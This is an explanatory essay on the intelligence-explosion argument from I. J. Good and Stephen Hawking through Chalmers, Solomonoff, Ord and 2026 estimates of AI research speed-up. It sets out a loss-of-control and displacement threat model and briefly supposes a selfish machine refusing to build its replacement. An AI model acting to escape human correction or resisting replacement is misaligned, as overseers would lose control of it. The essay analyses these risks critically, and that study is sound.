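# The argument that self-improving AI would outpace and displace humans

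## What the argument says, from Good to Hawking

The argument from self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) is that machines able to design better machines would improve too fast for people to keep up, and would eventually replace them. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known short statement of it in a BBC interview in December 2014.

An interviewer had asked Hawking about the new system he used to communicate. Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and Intel had built the system with help from the keyboard company SwiftKey. Its software learned from his earlier word choices and suggested the words he might want next. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014), Hawking called such primitive AI very useful, then said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said that such a system would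 begin to develop without human help and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". Humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete, he said, and the machines would supersede them.

Hawking gave no reason why the rate should keep increasing. In a later chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, he credited the idea of repeated self-improvement to the British statistician I. J. Good.

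### Good's machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could produce something better than itself. The result, he wrote, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

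Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, though he also allowed that the human race might "become redundant". He thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He also considered the worry that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

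Good (1959) had been blunter about work in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM. He imagined people using a machine costing perhaps $100 million to design a better one. After the resulting "explosion", machines would handle all the problems of science and technology and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought this could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also worried about the speed of the change, because he expected mechanical brains to be of little use until they neared a critical size. That would leave a very short transition between having no good machine and having a great many. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that transition and give people a chance to adapt.

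Hawking began discussing the economy later than Good did. Opening a research centre in October 2016, he said that AI "will bring great disruption to our economy". In the next sentence of the transcript, in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), he turned to an AI with a will of its own. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking* (2016) reported his warning that December that automation would cut deeply into middle-class jobs, worsen inequality and risk political upheaval. At the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2017 he said "could" instead of "will", though he added, in the longer quotation that Factor printed, that clever machines might "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". His later chapter is more optimistic and says that automating jobs may bring prosperity and equality. He seems never to have decided whether the loss of work was a harm in itself.

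### The five steps

Taken together, the two men's statements make an argument of five steps:

1. AI becomes better than people at designing AI.
2. Each improvement speeds the next.
3. People cannot adapt at that pace.
4. People lose control: they can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.
5. AI displaces people, who lose work, income or decision-making power to it, with severe economic disruption.

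Step 1 makes possible a strong form of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which in turn helps build one better still. People may still do part of the work. Step 2 adds an *intelligence explosion*, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, so that years of advances take months or less. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) counts even cases where the gains quickly die out as recursive self-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise notes that when a system gets better at improving itself over a few generations, this does not by itself show sustained acceleration.

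Step 3 depends on step 2, because "that pace" is the pace of the explosion. Steps 4 and 5 require much weaker assumptions. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected efficient low-grade robots to cause unemployment even though they "would take their orders from people". Loss of control doesn't require an explosion either. An early reply to Hawking in The Conversation observed that people already delegate air traffic, share trading and weapons guidance to computers, and that such systems could slip out of control and be hard to turn off without any machine consciously taking over.

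So someone who refutes step 2 has not disposed of steps 4 and 5. Nor do lost jobs count as evidence of an explosion.

### What "designing AI" involves

Good pictured one machine drawing up plans for another. Present practice looks different, and the vocabulary matters for everything that follows.

An *AI model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, often billions of them, that no person writes by hand. They are set by *training*, in which a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the settings to reduce it. Predicting the next word, as Hawking's speech software did, is also the basic training task of today's language models, though developers then reward them for solving problems. *Compute* is the computing power that developers need to train models, run them and carry out research experiments. An *AI agent*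 is a model that software allows to act over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several that measure how well AI does machine-learning research, including PaperBench and MLE-Bench.

Designing AI mostly means proposing a change to the training method, data or code, testing it at small scale, and putting what works into the next model. This doesn't require a program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop involving AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. The *generation time* is how long one pass through the loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helped build.

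Progress can come from hardware or software. Hardware progress means more chips or better ones, and it is slowed by the need for factories and electricity. Software progress means better algorithms, data and code, which get more out of existing chips, and a developer can copy an improved program almost at once. A very fast loop would therefore probably have to run through software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports the sceptics' reply that testing ideas eventually requires experiments, which also use compute, so the supply of chips would limit how much extra thinking could speed up progress.

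### What "unquestionably" leaves out

The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed Good's paragraph in *The Singularity* (2010). He quotes it only as far as the last invention, leaving out the condition that the machine be docile. He first asks whether machines far above the human level will come at all, which is a question about steps 1 and 2.

He distinguishes AI, which has at least human-level intelligence; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

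Good's reasoning supports the last premise, and Chalmers writes it out as an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its maker, and δ the margin by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence. If every AIₙ can produce an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will reach AI++. The conclusion depends on that condition and on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

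Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so capability keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above where it began. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but only the first case is an explosion.

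Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the thesis plausible. He argued that small differences in human ability make large differences to what people design. His example was that Alan Turing produced the computer, while an average person produced nothing as important. This shows that a modest advantage can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence that the same advantage keeps producing gains as large once designers have used up the easier discoveries.

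The argument also depends on how long each generation takes to build the next. If each took twice as long as the one before, capability could keep rising forever, but more and more slowly. Chalmers supports his "soon after" with a separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware as well as being more intelligent.

He also argues that runaway growth in programming ability might bring little growth in the ability to solve social problems or wage war, and getting from step 2 to step 4 depends on abilities of that kind. He guesses that the most likely obstacle is motivational, since people or the machines may choose not to build the next system.

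Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the IEET website that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper partly addresses this by replacing "intelligence" with any capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of that capacity, such as programming ability. This version makes a weaker, testable claim.

Good knew that his argument depended on a premise. In 1962 he considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" and judged it "odds on" that it did not. He already used the word "unquestionably" in that essay, to describe the explosive development in science that would follow once people had built such a machine and asked it to design a better one. He was certain only about what would happen if those conditions were met, and a ceiling could prevent that.

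### The first replies to Hawking

Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that "we will remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". He accepted that full AI would probably come within a few decades, so he was disputing step 4 and its timing. He did not explain how people would stay in charge, and he admitted that nobody can quite know what happens once a machine exceeds human intelligence. It might help people infinitely, sideline them or destroy them. Hawking described these possible outcomes in almost the same words in Lisbon three years later.

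In a notice at Imperial College London, Ingram paired Hawking's warning with Murray Shanahan's video introduction to AI and counted Shanahan among many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. The notice is evidence that specialists disagreed with Hawking, but it contains no argument against any particular step of the argument.

*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a comment from Goldsmiths, University of London, grants that a runaway effect would follow if a program could realise all of human mentality. It argues that no program can, because computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. The first two claims barely weaken the five steps. Chalmers had already stipulated that intelligence, in the argument, means what a system does, and a machine that designs better machines without understanding anything would still start the process. The claim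 about mathematical insight matters more, because it implies a limit on what machines can produce. The comment adds that limited machines can be dangerous too, giving the example of autonomous weapons whose interactions escalate with no human in the loop.

### Is biological evolution the right clock?

None of these replies addressed step 3, which is the oddest of the five as Hawking worded it. If the standard is biological evolution, the step is true but almost trivial, because railways and telephones also changed far faster than human genes, and people adapted to both.

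They did so by learning, by making tools and by changing institutions such as schools, firms and laws. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* (2024) gives the example of the Inuit. Natural selection altered how their bodies handle a high-fat diet, but they can live in the Arctic because their ancestors developed and refined clothing, buildings and ways of hunting. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) explains why culture should evolve faster than genes. People can improve a skill on purpose and pass on the improvement, while genetic variation arises from random mutation. Knowledge can also spread in ways that genes cannot. The paper notes that the evidence for this difference in speed had until then been anecdotal.

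Culture also changes at different speeds. According to *Schrödinger's What is Life?* (2023), farming and cities spread over thousands of years, and new gadgets over months. Somebody can learn to use a new AI tool in a few weeks, but retraining for another occupation may take years, and a school system or legislature can easily take a decade to change course.

Hawking's sentence can be read more charitably as a claim about the unaided brain. Learning does not speed up neurons, and the University of Cambridge's 2016 announcement mentions limited memory and slow biochemical processing as constraints that machines escape. People may well be unable to match such machines unaided, but losing a contest with a machine does not mean being unable to live alongside it. People can use some AI systems to check others, as long as they can still judge the results. They can also try to influence the pace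 of AI progress, as Good hoped to in 1959.

When the right timescales are compared, step 3 holds if the time between AI generations is much shorter than the time the slowest necessary institutions need to respond, and if each generation brings a large enough change to require a response. Legislatures and schools would have some chance of keeping up with a big advance every ten years, but not with one every ten weeks, regardless of how quickly human genes change.

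## A model of computers that design faster computers

Speeding up the researchers would be the most direct way to shorten the time between generations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out what would happen if computers took over designing faster computers. Every few years, engineers had doubled the computing power that a dollar buys. If computers did that work, each doubling would also double how fast the designers think, so the next doubling would take half as long.

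Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives a simplified version of the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then 6 months, 3 months and so on. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. This total never exceeds 4, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into 4 years, and computing speed becomes infinite at that point. Most of the increase comes at the very end. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times faster, and only about 34 hours of the 4 years remain.

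This model assumes step 1 of Hawking's argument. Step 2, the acceleration, follows from a further assumption that only the speed of thought limits research.

Solomonoff's own version was slower and included a budget. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human community at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy artificial researchers equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. His two equations are

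dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

The community grows as fast as the money can buy machines, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. The constant a is about 0.173, so computing power per dollar doubles every four years if c stays at 1. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R = 1, after 11.11 years if R = 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R = 0.01. With a hundredth of the money, c takes less than five times as long to become infinite, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between cheaper computing and a larger community.

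He did not believe the model's prediction of infinity, writing that such results usually show that the equations are breaking down. He doubted the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, since that had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within 11 years, which was enough to make him worry about step 3. He imagined relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, when any one of them might take a person years to understand.

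In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk, posted the two-year version to a mailing list under the name "recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of chip performance. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument that computer power doubles every two years of the designers' own subjective time. William Kitchen (1996), in the same thread, thought that speed alone would be enough once machines matched human designers. But he disputed the assumption that each doubling takes a fixed amount of thought, because computers already helped to design computers, through simulators and layout tools, and the number of human designers had also grown. Kitchen expected automation to shorten the doubling time and then leave it constant.

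Ord agrees that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital. If each doubling takes more thought than the last, doubling the speed of thought will not halve the time until the next one.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A standard equation captures this with a single number. Let A be some measure of capability, and suppose it improves at a speed that depends on its present level:

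dA/dt = kA^p.

Here k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^p. But A must now grow by twice as much to double again, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the results are as follows.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
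| 0 | takes twice as long | straight line |
| 0.5 | takes 41% longer | rises with the square of time |
| 1 | takes the same time | exponential |
| 1.1 | takes 7% less time | infinite after about 30 years |
| 1.5 | takes 29% less time | infinite after 6.8 years |
| 2 | takes half the time | infinite after 4 years |

The 2-year, 1-year, 6-month series is the case p = 2. For any p above 1, A becomes infinite at the date t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and growth towards one is *singular growth*.

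The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached the same kind of result in a different way. He assumed that computer speed V rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge W. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, this gives Moore's law. If computers add to it in proportion to their own speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the singularity. He called the link between V and W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. These still produced a singularity until he made V proportional to W, which gave only exponential growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that if V is proportional to W^p, the singularity comes later as p falls towards 1 but still occurs for any p above 1.

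Economists have tried to estimate p from the returns to past research. In most of their recent models, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, so a higher A means more artificial researchers on the same chips, not necessarily cleverer ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on increasing their own intelligence. Hanson's complaint that computer power is not smartness therefore still applies to the models, but it doesn't show that their results are exaggerated.

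### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. A quantity reaches infinity in a finite time only if the times it takes to pass through all the successive stages of its growth add up to a finite total.

Suppose the percentage growth rate equals the logarithm of A, so that dA/dt = A log A with time in years. The growth rate then keeps rising, which makes the growth *super-exponential*. Going from 10 to 100 takes 0.69 years, from 100 to 1,000 takes 0.41, from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 0.29, and from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 0.22. These times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. In general, if dA/dt = f(A)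 and f(A) stays positive, growth is singular, meaning A becomes infinite in finite time, exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite.

Growth of this sort could arise if A counted AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log A form because he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. But this form covers only a narrow range of cases. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and a modest rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas would push growth below A log A. Ord would have considered the whole range a minor point if AI research were a continuous process.

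### Why the length of the loop matters

AI research moves in steps, because developers have to build a system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone near its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. In AI development the steps may last months or years.

Suppose each pass through the loop takes a year and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², capability also starts at 1 but becomes infinite after one year, when the stepped version has only reached 2. The stepped version is still finite at any given date, because it has taken a finite number of steps, each of finite size. Larger gains per pass would not change this, so singular growth is impossible as long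 as the generation time stays above some minimum.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result from a model in which an improvement starts to speed up research only after developers have deployed it. Any fixed delay removes the singularity. With a 3-month delay and the assumed feedback strength, the logarithm of capability still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system a thousand times better than today's would become a million times better in roughly that time. The proof does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel.

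For growth to be singular, then, the loops have to keep getting shorter, and quickly enough. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Infinitely many loops must fit into a finite time, and the gains from them must add up to more than any limit. If Tₙ is the duration of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the gain from it, growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

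Both conditions must be met. Loops of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on satisfy the requirement on time, but loops of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on do not, although they also shrink towards zero. A fixed gain per loop is enough to satisfy the requirement on gains. *What Improves, Who Drives It* also cautions that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Evidence that AI systems are contributing more to research is therefore not yet evidence that the loops are getting shorter.

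The theorem is not a test for danger, because growth that is not singular can cause people far more trouble than growth that is. Two examples adapted from Ord show this. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits. This growth is not singular, because A never becomes infinite. Now suppose the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A takes about 100 years to become infinite, and in the first two years it rises only from 1 to about 3.

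### The series with a three-month floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's best chips could take decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a model, takes months. An AI agent can take just seconds to redesign the software that surrounds it, but these improvements will probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

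Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computers are 16 times faster after 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes 3 months, as does every doubling after it. At the 4-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original series, computers are 32 times faster than at the start.

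From then on, growth is exponential, at four doublings (16-fold) a year, compared with 41% a year at the beginning. With a floor of one year, which may be more realistic for new generations of chips, growth would settle at one doubling a year after 3 years. A longer floor makes it easier to keep up, which is why some of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development would legally require a wait between generations.

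A 3-month floor would do little to weaken step 3, because few legislatures can respond to anything in 3 months. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, people would still have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### Phases and ceilings

Putting a floor on generation time together with a limit on capability, Ord describes a path that he finds quite plausible:

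- Capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research.
- AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate itself climbs. This stretch is super-exponential.
- The loops reach their shortest length, and growth is exponential again at machine speed.
- Improvements run out, and the curve bends over into a plateau.

On this path, the acceleration that Hawking described is temporary. It stops when the loop cannot get any shorter, perhaps long before capability approaches a limit. The exponential growth at machine speed also depends on each loop multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each loop added a constant amount instead, growth would become linear.

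Ord distinguishes several limits on machine intelligence, some much higher than others, whereas Good had bet in 1962 that there was no limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Any reasoner within the solar system has the energy of only one star. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same compute. Training data may lack skills that nobody has written down. Self-improvement could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

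The height of the plateau affects steps 4 and 5. People might well keep control of machines somewhat more able than themselves, but would have much less chance of controlling machines near the physical limits. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord compared a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to an exceptionally bright graduate applying for a first job. It would still need experience of particular companies and trades, which he guessed might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If he is right, people could keep senior jobs until well after an intelligence explosion.

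### The choice of scale

The model treats A as a number, but researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence, and the choice of unit can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. Chess players, for example, have Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Ord points out that neither description is more correct.

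The same progress can even look infinite. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails on 4% of tasks, and its failure rate drops by one percentage point each year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fourth year. This means only that the system now gets every task of that kind right. Ord borrows the physicists' term *coordinate singularity* for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. He gives a similar warning about the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

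Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. Singular growth remains singular, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. Super-exponential growth can become exponential, however, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. Comparing dates avoids part of this difficulty. If AI reaches in one month a level that it would otherwise have reached in a year, that is true on any scale that ranks AI systems in the same order. But the comparison requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

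### What a finite record can show

The mathematics shows what follows from a given loop, but not the shortest possible generation time, the height of the ceiling or the true relation between capability and the speed of research. Ord warns that observing the process for a while will not show whether growth is singular, because that depends on its whole future course, and growth can speed up or slow down later. Suppose an AI measure, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never becomes infinite. Ord still counts more-than-proportional returns as some evidence for an explosion. He would also watch how those returns change and how far generation times can fall, and he suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

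World population also shows that a growth curve can fit a long record and still fail. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The curve had some success as a forecast after publication but eventually failed, and the growth rate of world population has been falling since the 1960s. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster never expected population to become infinite and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would intervene.

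Stronger assumptions make detection possible, though it can come late. Li and colleagues considered an observer who wants at most a 5% chance of error and knows two things that real observers don't: the initial rate of improvement and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement raises capability by 1% and p is 1.39, their formula implies that the observer must see about 130 improvements, and roughly 60% of the expected wait for the singularity then remains. Larger improvements leave less warning. If each one doubles capability, less than a tenth of the expected wait remains after nine of them.

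Ord therefore bases his forecast more on judgement than on his theorem. He told Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He thinks the outcome depends largely on whether AI progress comes mostly from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or needs rare new ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

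## The estimate that AI research could speed up tenfold

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that once machines did all AI research, its pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. The 22 economists and computer scientists who wrote the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

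The result holds only if a quantity called r stays at the value estimated from past data and no other bottleneck appears. Most of the objections are about one of these conditions.

The calculation is about a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, one caused by software progress alone while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. It assumes step 1 of Hawking's argument and tests whether step 2 follows.

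### Counting artificial researchers

When AI systems get better at research, a laboratory in effect gains more and faster researchers. Those researchers build better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

To estimate how large the workforce could be, Chan and colleagues divided the amount of text that a company's machines can produce in a day by the amount a machine produces in a researcher's working day. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5·10⁵ tokens in runs of up to 8 hours. So the workforce would be

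10¹³ / (5·10⁵) = 2·10⁷,

or about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. If it had to think ten times longer, the 20 million would shrink to 2 million. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

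A third assumption is that 20 million researchers could all find useful work. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel add dramatically to what AI can do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that the more agents a laboratory assigns to a problem, the more of their work will be lost or repeated. But even if only one in a thousand of the 20 million made a real contribution, that would still be 20,000 researchers.

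The AI workforce would also keep growing without any new chips. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold expansion would take between eight months and two years, or longer in practice, since cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

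### Where the condition r > 1 comes from

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems may get harder at the same time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind one gets by putting thought into designing minds. He noted that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the question its present form in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it had been growing.

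Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists commonly apply to innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

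As long as people do the research, E grows only when laboratories hire, so better software doesn't increase it. Once research is fully automated, better software can increase E. If A doubles because models need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A. If A doubles because training has become more efficient, the laboratory gets more capable researchers rather than a larger number of them. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A in this case too, though they call the assumption potentially questionable.

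Writing E = kA and substituting gives

(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β).

The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β. The *returns to research effort*, r, is the ratio λ/β, so growth accelerates if r > 1. This is the same as p > 1 in Ord's equation, because the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β here.

### From r to seventeen months

The estimates of λ and β come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

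The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If that is the length of the first doubling, the next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

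4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then AI software is several hundred times as efficient as at the start, and the ninth doubling has taken about two weeks.

Ho and Whitfill's data leave a lot of room around these averages. Their 90% credible intervals, the ranges that their method gives a 90% chance of containing the true r, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one lies wholly above 1. If β stays at 1.01 and λ varies, the same model gives these results:

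| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | takes 54% longer | never |
| 0.73 | takes 21% longer | never |
| 1.07 | takes 5% less time | about 7 years |
| 1.39 | takes 24% less time | 17 months |
| 2.09 | takes 54% less time | under 8 months |
| 2.71 | takes 70% less time | under 6 months |
| 3.21 | takes 79% less time | about 5 months |

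At r = 0.73 the software would still improve, but the ninth doubling would take about 21 months instead of two weeks. Governments could perhaps cope with that, or with the seven-year case. So step 3 depends on how far r is above 1, and the data are barely enough to determine whether it is above 1.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. The size of λ affects the timing, which depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration would take 32 months.

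The equation also predicts infinite progress after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues reject the infinity, as Solomonoff did, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI nears physical limits. The 17-month estimate leaves out the sudden jump in labour at full automation. If a laboratory's workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would imply, implausibly, that progress became about 16,000 times as fast. Economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

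Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r may differ from the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could make their estimates of r too high or too low. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from having more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they train with little. This would make r lower if the stock of chips were fixed. The true r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the first stage of training, and because a very capable artificial researcher might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill say that experts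 disagree about a software explosion mainly because strong evidence is lacking.

### What could hold the pace down

The only obstacle included in r is that new ideas get harder to find. It has taken more and more researchers to keep up a steady pace in farming and drug development, and to sustain Moore's law. An r above 1 means that AI research labour would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The equation leaves out everything research needs besides labour.

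Compute for experiments is probably the most serious omission. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other work. Suppose an experiment is informative only if its size is proportional to that of the largest models. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But the largest models also become, in effect, ten times bigger, so useful experiments must be ten times bigger too, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible under those conditions.

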